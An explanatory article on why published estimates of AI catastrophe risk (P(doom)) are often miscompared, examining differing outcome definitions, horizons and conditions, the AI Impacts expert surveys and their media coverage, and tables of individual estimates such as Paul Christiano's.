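# Mismatched comparisons of AI catastrophe estimates in media and reports

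## What a catastrophe figure states and what a comparison requires

Researchers, company heads, forecasters and survey respondents have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) does humanity some enormous and usually irreversible harm. Such an estimate is informally called P(doom), a term with no fixed outcome, deadline or condition. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The term spread to the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the danger.

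Newspapers and encyclopedias often print these numbers side by side, which can make them look more opposed than they are. Suppose Anna gives a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050. Ben gives a 40% chance that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), if built, would kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Ben looks thirteen times as worried as Anna, but one person could hold both estimates. That person might think superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving by 2050, and that its arrival would bring a 10% chance of quick extinction and a further 30% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of the future. Ben's figure is then 10% + 30% = 40%. Anna's is 30% × 10% = 3%, provided weaker AI adds no risk of extinction.

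### The parts of a figure

Anna and Ben differ in the event they have in mind, the deadline and an assumption. Published figures differ in these ways and several others.

The outcome definition is the event that a figure is about. The word "catastrophe" alone does not specify that event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. A 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome is therefore a much milder forecast than a 5% chance of an existential one.

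The horizon is the date or period within which the event must happen to count. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked one group about the next 100 years and other groups about the future with no date. Informal usage is even less precise. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, writes that people use the term to mean "within 5-10 years" or "within 80-200 years", among other things, and that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any point in the indefinite future. A comment under the post describes people who think that today's language models will never reach human-level AI, but that whatever does reach it will be hard to keep in line with human wishes. Someone with this view would give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

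A condition is an assumption behind a figure. Ben's condition is that somebody builds superintelligence. Another common condition, how hard people try to prevent the disaster, is easily left out. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists 18% and 5%, from two expert surveys, alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for the 21st century. It also explains that Ord's figure already allows for serious efforts to reduce the risk, and that without them the risk would probably be far higher. A reader who sees only the list cannot know this. Careful researchers include both the horizon and the condition in the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated in September 2025 how severe each type of harm would be over the next five years, under two stated scenarios.

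Catastrophe figures also differ in the causes they cover. Grey and Segerie distinguish misuse (people deliberately do harm with AI), misalignment (the AI pursues goals its makers did not intend) and systemic risk (harm that nobody intends arises from the way AI spreads through an economy or a state). A figure for misalignment alone leaves out a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen. Some figures cover more than AI. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) wrote that estimates of 10–20% were fairly typical for existential risk from all sources this century.

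A comparison also requires knowing who answered. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of their researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question and got a median of 10%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of an audience at Harvard chose the 40–60% band before the event began. The paper attributes the difference from the researchers' 5% partly to the audience's self-selection, and partly to an added parenthetical in the question, the use of answer bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

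Even when the group and the question stay the same, the choice of statistic can greatly change the reported figure. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5%, the mean is 17.2%, and 40% of the group gives at least a 10% chance. A reporter could truthfully print any of these. The real survey gave similar results, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and, depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents at 10% or more. Grey and Segerie cite the survey for a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The median answer to that question was 5%, and the question also covered permanent disempowerment, so they report the higher statistic and apply it to a narrower event.

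The last part is what kind of number the figure is. Most catastrophe figures are beliefs. Bostrom describes this kind of probability as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence. A market price is what traders pay for a contract that pays a fixed sum if an event occurs. A risk budget is a decision about how much risk is acceptable, usually per year or per facility, not a forecast. These differences are easy to miss because "risk" has several senses. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that writers use the word for both the cause of an unwanted event and its probability.

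### Extinction, permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe

The outcome definition probably causes the most trouble of these parts, because three different outcomes often share one label. Extinction is the death of all humans. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but irreversibly loses control of its future. Existential catastrophe includes both, along with other outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as extinction, permanent disempowerment, or a collapse of civilization from which the survivors can never recover.

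Bostrom's definition is broader. It covers both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is only one of his four classes of existential catastrophe. Another, permanent stagnation, includes a world in which progress permanently levels off somewhat above today's standard of living, which many people would call a decent future.

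So a person can give a low figure for extinction and a high one for existential catastrophe without contradiction. A disaster causes extinction only if it reaches the last survivors, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, human populations are scattered and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster. People and institutions might hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until nobody can realistically take the decisions back, and they might be healthy and rich throughout. Someone who finds disempowerment likely and extinction far-fetched could reasonably answer 4% for extinction and 40% for existential catastrophe.

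Forecasters also need a definition that lets someone judge whether the event has happened. Jhrosenberg, who worked on one forecasting study, explains on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team first wanted a definition close to Ord's but could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the loss of humanity's long-term potential. They kept the label "existential catastrophe" but defined it as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that, starting before 2100, world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is far easier to judge, but it excludes a prosperous, populous world under the permanent control of AI, which is the outcome that some of the most worried people expect.

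Even the assumption that extinction is always an existential catastrophe needs checking. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species, so he need not count it as a loss if our descendants gradually change into something else. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential only on the stated assumption that no successors carry humanity's prospects forward.

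### Three rules

Three rules of probability do most of the work in comparing figures. Each applies to one person's beliefs at one time.

1. A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Example: whoever gives 4% to extinction must give at least 4% to "extinction or permanent disempowerment".
2. A longer horizon cannot lower the probability. Example: 4% by 2050 means at least 4% by 2100.
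3. An unconditional figure, one that already allows for the chance that the technology does not arrive in time, equals P(technology arrives by T) × P(catastrophe by T given arrival), plus any risk without arrival. Example: a 40% chance of arrival and a 25% risk given arrival make 10%; if the remaining 60% carries a 1% risk, that adds 0.6 points, for a total of 10.6%.

The first rule applies to causes as well as outcomes. Catastrophe from misaligned AI cannot be more probable than catastrophe from misaligned or misused AI, because the second category includes the first.

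The second rule gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be large. An annual hazard is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A constant annual hazard of 0.1% gives a probability of 1.0% over ten years and 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) over a hundred. Two people who both held this belief would give figures almost ten times apart if one were asked about ten years and the other about a hundred.

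The third rule is easy to misapply in two ways. The first is to ignore the deadline. Ben's 40% has no deadline, so it can't be used directly in a calculation for 2050. A superintelligence that arrives in 2049 would have only a year to do its damage, so the risk by 2050 given arrival may be well below 40%. The opening example avoided this problem by making the extinction quick. The second mistake is to drop the final term without justification. In a similar sum, Sienicki and Sienicki split existential risk into the part that passes through a civilization-scale AI catastrophe and the part that does not, such as a gradual loss of control. They warn that the second part can be dropped only if it is explicitly assumed to be zero. Because the unconditional figure depends so heavily on the chance of arrival, readers can infer very little about it from a conditional figure alone. Speakers rarely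 supply the other information needed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks P(doom) into four component probabilities and reports that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had yet asked experts for any of them.

Survey answers do not always follow the rule that a narrower outcome can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Grace and colleagues asked one random subset of respondents about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", and another about the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is narrower. Respondents gave higher answers to the narrower question, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. This is unlikely to be chance, since the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error and the 2022 survey produced the same order. Mentioning loss of control apparently made the danger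 more vivid.

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to spread 100% over outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. Direct questions about extinction and disempowerment, asked without that assumption, drew means of 14.4% to 19.4%. An unconditional probability is a weighted average of the risk with the technology and the risk without it, so a coherent person who gave both 9% and 14.4% would have to think a future without such machines is more dangerous than one with them. Hardly anyone believes that, so the question format is a more likely explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace and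 colleagues cite a far more extreme case, in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about AI risk in different ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart. A gap of a few points between two differently worded surveys is therefore weak evidence that their respondents think differently.

### The test for disagreement

Two figures conflict only if no coherent set of beliefs could include both, where "coherent" means only that the beliefs obey the rules of probability. Anna's 3% and Ben's 40% don't conflict, as the arithmetic at the start showed. Now suppose that Carla gives a 10% chance of extinction from AI by 2050, and Dmitri gives a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI by 2100, both without conditions. Dmitri's estimate covers more outcomes and a longer period, so anyone who accepts Carla's 10% must give his event at least 10%. Carla and Dmitri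 therefore disagree.

The test is deliberately lenient. Two figures can pass even if the speakers disagree about nearly everything. Anna, for example, might think superintelligence is almost certain by 2050 and fairly safe, in which case she would reject Ben's 40%, but a reader couldn't tell this from her 3% alone. Where a speaker gave no outcome, date or condition, almost any two figures will pass, because a reader can fill the gaps in a way that makes them compatible. Nobody can then tell whether the speakers disagree, so a headline reporting a split has no more support than one reporting a consensus.

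Medians, prices and limits need more care because none of them is simply one person's belief. A median of 5% is compatible with any individual answer, including 0% and 100%. A limit is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, so it cannot contradict a forecast. An engineer can consistently believe that a plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and that 0.01% is the most anyone should accept, which gives her a reason to shut the plant.

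## How survey medians became "half of AI researchers"

In 2023 the claim spread that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. It goes back to AI Impacts, a research organization that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question in the 2022 survey had a median answer of 10%, but it asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and only 162 people answered it. A nearly identical question in the same survey had a median of 5%.

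### The questions of 2022

Between June and August 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put many of its questions to only a random subset of respondents.

Two of those questions were worded as in 2023. One asked for the probability of extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", and the other asked for the probability of the same outcomes from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Neither question set a deadline. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% among the 149 people who answered the first question and 10% among the 162 who answered the second.

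The survey also asked everyone a more general question. Respondents were to assume that machines will outdo human workers at every task, which AI Impacts calls "high-level machine intelligence", and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. The 559 people who answered gave the worst effect a median of 5% and a mean of 14%, and 48% of them gave it at least 10%. The announcement of the results, *2022 AI expert survey results*, reported the 5% median. It added that the 2016 survey had produced the same number and that a similar survey by other researchers had produced 2%.

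### Half of whom, and a 10% chance of what

In a talk in March 2023, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, turned the 10% median into the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because we can't control AI. A month later the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote in Time that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Tegmark also left out the cause named in the survey question, loss of control, which Harris had kept.

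The word "half" is correct for the people who answered the question. If the median is 10%, at least half of them gave 10% or more.

The outcome is a bigger problem, because the survey question combined extinction with permanent loss of control. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a 12% chance that it permanently takes control from us would answer 13%, and the headline would count that person among those who give extinction at least 10%. The share who would give extinction alone at least 10% can't be larger than the share who gave the combined outcome at least 10%, but it could be much smaller, and the survey can't show by how much. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticisms of the surveys, concedes this. It says that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.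 It also warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading shorthand, because it may bring to mind different causes than "permanent and severe human disempowerment" does.

"AI researchers" is also too broad a name for 162 people who replied to an invitation. Most of the people AI Impacts contacted never took part, so the respondents were not a random sample of the field. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for a share of one half.

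The figure also depends on which question is quoted. A speaker who quoted the other one could have said, just as truthfully, that half of the respondents gave at least 5%. There is a case for Harris's choice, because anyone who puts the risk from loss of control at 10% should put the risk from AI advances as a whole at least as high. But the gap between the two medians seems to be an effect of wording, and if it is, neither number is a better measure of what researchers think.

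Harris and Tegmark could have made a fairly similar claim based on more than three times as many answers. Nearly half of 559 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence is built. That claim would have been wordier, and it still wouldn't have been about extinction alone.

### The "4% response rate"

Critics of the headline went after the sample. They divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted, got 3.8%, and called this a response rate of 4%. The division is right, but it mixes people who declined to answer with people who never saw the question. Three steps lead from 4,271 to 162:

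- Of the 4,271 people contacted, 738 took the survey (17.3%).
- Of those 738, 536 finished it (72.6%).
- Of those 536, about 162 answered this particular question (30.2%).

The last step is almost entirely the result of AI Impacts giving different questions to different respondents. Grace and colleagues report that more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so at most 180 people can have seen this one.

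The drop from 17.3% to 3.8% is a factor of about 4.6. Random assignment accounts for a factor of about 3, people who quit partway for about 1.4, and people who skipped the question for at most 1.1. (This assumes that those who quit had not yet reached the extinction questions, which came at the end in 2023.) A fair response rate for 2022 is therefore 17%, or 12.5% if only finished surveys count. The small number of answers widens the margin of error but doesn't make the answers less representative, because a random sample of a group resembles the whole group.

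The critics would have had a better case if they had looked at the second step. More than a quarter of the 2022 respondents quit before the end, and people who found the survey silly or alarmist may have been more likely to quit. AI Impacts answers this worry with data from 2023, when 95% finished. It calculates that the 2023 medians would still be 5% even if the least concerned 5% had all left early and the next least concerned 5% had skipped the question. The same calculation doesn't work for 2022. In the worst case, where everyone who quit that year would have given less than 10% on the loss-of-control question, "at least half" falls to about 36% of the people who started (0.5 × 0.726, the share who finished).

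### Who chose to answer

The larger worry is the people who never started the survey, who made up 83% of those contacted in 2022 and 85% in 2023. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024), a summary of the 2023 results, wrote that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently.

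We can infer almost nothing about the whole group without an assumption about the non-respondents. In 2023, 47% of respondents who got the question about "future AI advances" gave a probability of at least 10%. Among everyone contacted, the share could be anywhere from 7%, if no non-respondents would have given that answer, to 92%, if all of them would have. If one in five would have, the share is 24%.

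AI Impacts has several reasons for thinking that the truth is not near the lower end. It invites every author whose address it can find and pays respondents about $50 each, so that people with no special interest in the subject take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People who opened the survey could view three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of them left without answering anything, many probably before reaching that page.

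The organization's name might reveal the survey's subject. In 2022 AI Impacts sent some invitations with no logo and others with various combinations of logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, which is known for its warnings about AI. All the combinations it tried got response rates of 8–9% before reminders, though AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment.

People who were already very worried about AI are unlikely to account for the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the topic a particular interest of theirs.

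This argument is a better defense of the 5% median than of the claim about half of researchers. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If such people are overrepresented, the share of respondents answering 10% or more could be too high even though the median stays at 5%. The argument also doesn't cover researchers who skip the survey because they dislike the whole subject. AI Impacts knows of a few, and mentions a tiny informal poll in which they made up about 10% of non-respondents. In 2024 it provided a link where people who declined could say why. Twelve did, out of tens of thousands, and two of them said their reasons included wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

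Other differences shift the numbers in both directions. Women responded at about two thirds of the usual rate in 2023 and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, and their medians for extinction or disempowerment were higher, which may make the survey slightly understate concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions that expert surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

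AI Impacts also defends the response rate as ordinary. Based on an analysis of 199 surveys, it expected a rate of about 10% for an invitation list of more than 20,000, and its 2023 survey got 15% from a list of about that size. This is a fair reply to the charge that the survey was badly run, but it does not answer the reader's objection, because a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

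### Four wordings in 2023

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, drawn from six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts kept the questions from 2022 and added a version limited to the next 100 years. Each respondent who reached that part of the survey received one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random, and nearly everyone also answered the general question about high-level machine intelligence.

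| What the question asked about | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | none | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

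News stories often gave the result as "between 38% and 51%" of researchers. Those figures are the lowest and highest in the last column, which covers four different questions, but they can look like a margin of error around one number. Again, only the question about loss of control reached half. On the general question, the share had fallen from 48% in 2022 to 38%, and the mean from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts collected these less alarming answers in the autumn of 2023, a few months after Harris and Tegmark had made the older numbers famous.

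Grace and colleagues mostly say that these respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance, but in one passage they write "a greater than 10% chance". DailyAI, a news site, quotes a tweet in which AI Impacts wrote "over 10%". People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers, and many presumably answer exactly 10%, so the two phrasings describe quite different groups. "At least" is correct for the loss-of-control question, because the median was exactly 10%. If 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would have been higher.

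The 100-year limit lowered the mean by about 2 points and the share at 10% or more by 6 points. In a discussion under *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, one reader attributed some of the difference between the answers to this limit, but thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. Whether it is far-fetched depends on when one expects very capable AI, and the respondents' answers about this were inconsistent. Taken together, they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. The 100-year limit gives respondents good reason to change their answer if they have 2116 in mind, but little reason if they have 2047 in mind.

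AI Impacts infers from the four questions together that the median researcher among its respondents puts at least 5% on extinction or a similar outcome. This inference is legitimate because a longer horizon or a broader cause can't lower a probability, and random assignment makes the groups comparable. But the same reasoning applied to the 10% for loss of control would imply at least 10% for AI advances in general, which contradicts the 5% that respondents gave when asked about that directly. The inference therefore holds as a cautious lower bound, but raising it to the highest median in the table would be a mistake.

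### Did the questions produce the worry?

In January 2024, an article in Scientific American reported the views of researchers who thought the survey was slanted toward alarm. One complaint was that the questions were framed from the standpoint of people who already fear a catastrophe, for instance by telling respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built.

The results contradict the critics on this last point. The question with the assumption had the lowest mean of the four, though its different format may explain this.

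The broader complaint is that repeatedly mentioning extinction in a survey will make respondents think it likely. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered a question about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction at all. It had also tested the questions on people who thought aloud while answering, so that researchers could hear how they interpreted the wording. It uses several wordings because earlier surveys had shown that wording affects answers.

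These are sensible precautions, but all four questions mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show what a very different question would produce. Karger and colleagues used such a question when they got extremely low estimates from some college graduates. They first told them about some unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

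AI Impacts doubts that its respondents are confused in the same way. It argues that a researcher who means 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how anybody would arrive at 5%. It adds that, as far as it knows, the effect has turned up only once, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. These arguments are convincing against the idea that people merely round up a tiny number, but less so if many respondents have no settled number and produce one to suit the question. Grace and colleagues themselves say that where small changes in wording greatly change the answers, even the average answer is not an accurate guide to what will happen.

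### A 5% chance and 5% of researchers

A survey like this produces two kinds of percentage: the probability that a person gives and the share of people who give it. Harris and Tegmark used both correctly in one sentence. Decrypt, a news site that mostly covers cryptocurrency, mistook a median probability of 5% for a share of about 5% of researchers.

In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but a reader of Decrypt would conclude that only about one AI researcher in 20 sees a danger of extinction. Decrypt's version understated how widely the concern was shared, whereas the "half of AI researchers" headline made the survey sound more alarming than it was.

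Other outlets mixed up the statistics. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quoted the outcome in full but called 5% the mean prediction, although the mean was 16.2%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported "an average estimate of 5%" for human extinction, which also leaves out disempowerment. "Average" can loosely cover the median, but most readers will take it for the mean, which was more than three times the median of 5% because a minority gave very high answers.

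Short and accurate summaries were possible. The tweet that DailyAI quotes said "human extinction or similar", although its "over 10%" was wrong. In Time, which had printed Tegmark's article, Pillay (2024) reported that a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or similarly severe outcomes. Pillay was less careful about another result, writing that the researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research" when the survey found that 70% wanted it prioritized more.

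Confusing shares with probabilities also makes different surveys seem to contradict each other. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents its survey as a corrective to media hype. Only 3% of the researchers surveyed said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, against 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The 3% is the share of researchers who put existential risk first, so it doesn't show that the survey roughly agrees with AI Impacts' 5% or conflicts with its 51%. A researcher can give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already here.

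AI Impacts' own respondents show the same pattern. In its 2023 survey, 86% said the spread of false information deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years, a higher share than for any other scenario. The two surveys may therefore reflect much the same opinions. AI Impacts compares its survey with one that did have a response rate of 4%, which appears to be the other survey discussed here.

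Grace and colleagues mention another survey that could be misreported in this way. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents only had to find the scenario plausible, and a person might agree whether they thought its probability was 2% or 60%, but a headline could easily present the result as a 36% risk of catastrophe. The outcome also differs from the one in AI Impacts' figure, because an all-out nuclear war would not necessarily cause extinction or a permanent loss of control.

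### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, describes the results in some detail. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues as before and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

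On the question about AI advances in general, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Together, the three extinction questions drew 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median for the general question had thus doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. This can be called a trend only if the question stayed the same, and it apparently did. Portfolio describes the question in Hungarian as the chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, which matches the 2022 and 2023 wording. AI Impacts also says it has used almost entirely identical questions every year.

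The doubling is nevertheless a poor measure of how much opinion changed. The mean for the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents favor round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while fewer than half of them answer 10% or more, then jump almost straight to 10% once a few more do. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, so a small shift was enough to move the median. Pooling the three extinction questions for 2023 in the same way gives a mean of about 16.6%, with about 47% of answers at 10% or more, compared with 18.2% and 51% a year later.

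The share's 4-point rise is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce with samples of this size, but it could still come from a change in who answered, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The earlier surveys don't show a steady climb either. The median for AI advances was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and answers to the general question became less pessimistic between those years. These numbers support at most a modest rise in concern during 2024.

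The famous headline fits the survey better now than when it first appeared. Portfolio reports that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10% or more, which includes the full outcome and matches the 51% from all three questions combined. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also names both outcomes. But it presents the survey as a broader sample alongside interviews in which AI company staff estimated the chance of extinction alone, so the two sets of numbers look more comparable than they are.

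The term "AI researchers" is still too broad. Portfolio states that the sample does not represent all AI experts or the whole industry. Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. The survey cannot show whether these researchers would have given higher or lower estimates.

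## Tables that list individuals' estimates under one column

Lists of individual estimates put answers to different questions, often given years apart, in one column, whereas a survey asks everyone the same question. Two such lists, the table in Wikipedia's article on P(doom) and PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, have become reference works. PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development. Globaïa's newer collection, *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, refers readers to both lists.

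On 29 November 2026 the Wikipedia table had 39 entries, from the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at up to 99.999999%. Each entry gave a name, a figure, a short description of the person and, for most, a date. The table had no columns for the outcome being estimated, the time horizon or the conditions the estimate assumed. The people listed included pioneers of the field and heads of AI companies, but also two technology journalists and a live streamer.

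PauseAI's list mixes individuals' estimates with survey averages and familiar dangers, and appears to run from the highest figure to the lowest. The risk from ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette comes just below the estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the yearly risk of a shark attack comes last. PauseAI also counts outcomes short of extinction as doom, such as a bioweapon that kills a large part of the population or a social collapse after a cyberattack. It warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, which "makes comparing a bit difficult".

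The following entries from the Wikipedia table show how much estimates in one column can differ in what they measure. The details come from the table and its footnotes and, for Christiano and Legg, from what they originally wrote.

| Person | Figure in the table | Event | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Powerful AI is built | 10 years after that |
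| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | AI takeover | Transformative AI arrives very soon | Not given |
| Shane Legg | c. 5–50% | Human extinction | Somebody builds human-level AI badly | About a year after that |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | Not given | Superintelligence is created | Not given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% and over 50% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None | Not given |
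| Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis | Over 0% | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### One interview, two headlines

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions, told the podcast Bankless that he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10–20%. He also said that the overall chance of doom might rise to about 50% soon after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023).

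Cuthbertson (2023) used Christiano's 50% estimate in the headline of an article for The Independent, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*. Al-Sibai used the top of his 10–20% range in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. Readers who saw both headlines could think that Christiano had contradicted himself. Cuthbertson kept the condition on the 50% estimate in the text, but left out the 10–20% and began with Christiano's belief in a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity". Readers would naturally take 50% for the chance that everyone dies.

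Christiano had already tried to prevent this. On 27 April, six days before the Independent's article, he published a breakdown of his views because people were misinterpreting the numbers from the podcast. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labor obsolete. The breakdown, which also appears in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, has three main figures:

- He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. This was made up of 15% for the AI that people build and 7% for still smarter AI that the first AI builds.
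- He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI. A takeover accounts for 11 points and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9.
- He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly "messed up" its future within the same ten years. This includes the 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths without one, and 15% for everything else.

The headline's 50% is the last of these estimates, 46%, rounded up. That 46% includes a 20% chance that most humans die. So in more than half of the futures that Christiano counted as ruined, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

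Even people who followed the subject closely misunderstood Christiano's view. One reader of the breakdown, whose own estimate for the 46% event was 80–90%, wrote that he had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. He had probably heard one of Christiano's other numbers.

The Wikipedia table lists Christiano's 50%, and a footnote correctly describes the event it refers to. But the footnote also lists his estimate for "human extinction" as about 20%, when that figure was for the death of more than half of all humans within a ten-year period. His estimate for extinction in that period could be well below 20%.

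The table also omits Christiano's assumption that people will do their best to prevent a disaster. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would raise his 15% estimate for one by AI that humans built to about 50%. It leaves out his request that readers treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

In September 2026 Christiano joined OpenAI's board. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. This statement assumes both superintelligence and a failure to improve alignment, while his 2023 figure didn't assume that failure. We therefore can't tell from them whether he has become more worried, even though "expects" suggests a probability above one half, which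 sounds gloomier than in 2023.

### Ranges and signs that aren't estimates

The Wikipedia table lists "10–90%" for Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In August 2022 he wrote about a "nearcast," which assumed that transformative AI would be developed very soon, in a world much like today's. He said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario under 10% or over 90%.

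Karnofsky thought nobody should be confident enough to go below 10% or above 90%, so his own estimate could have been 20% or 80%. PauseAI places him between the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque, whom Wikipedia lists at 70% and 50%. The middle of his range would put him in about the same place. His warning against confidence therefore looks like a fairly pessimistic forecast. Wikipedia gives the same "10–90%" for Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, without a footnote, and a reader can't tell whether it means the same thing.

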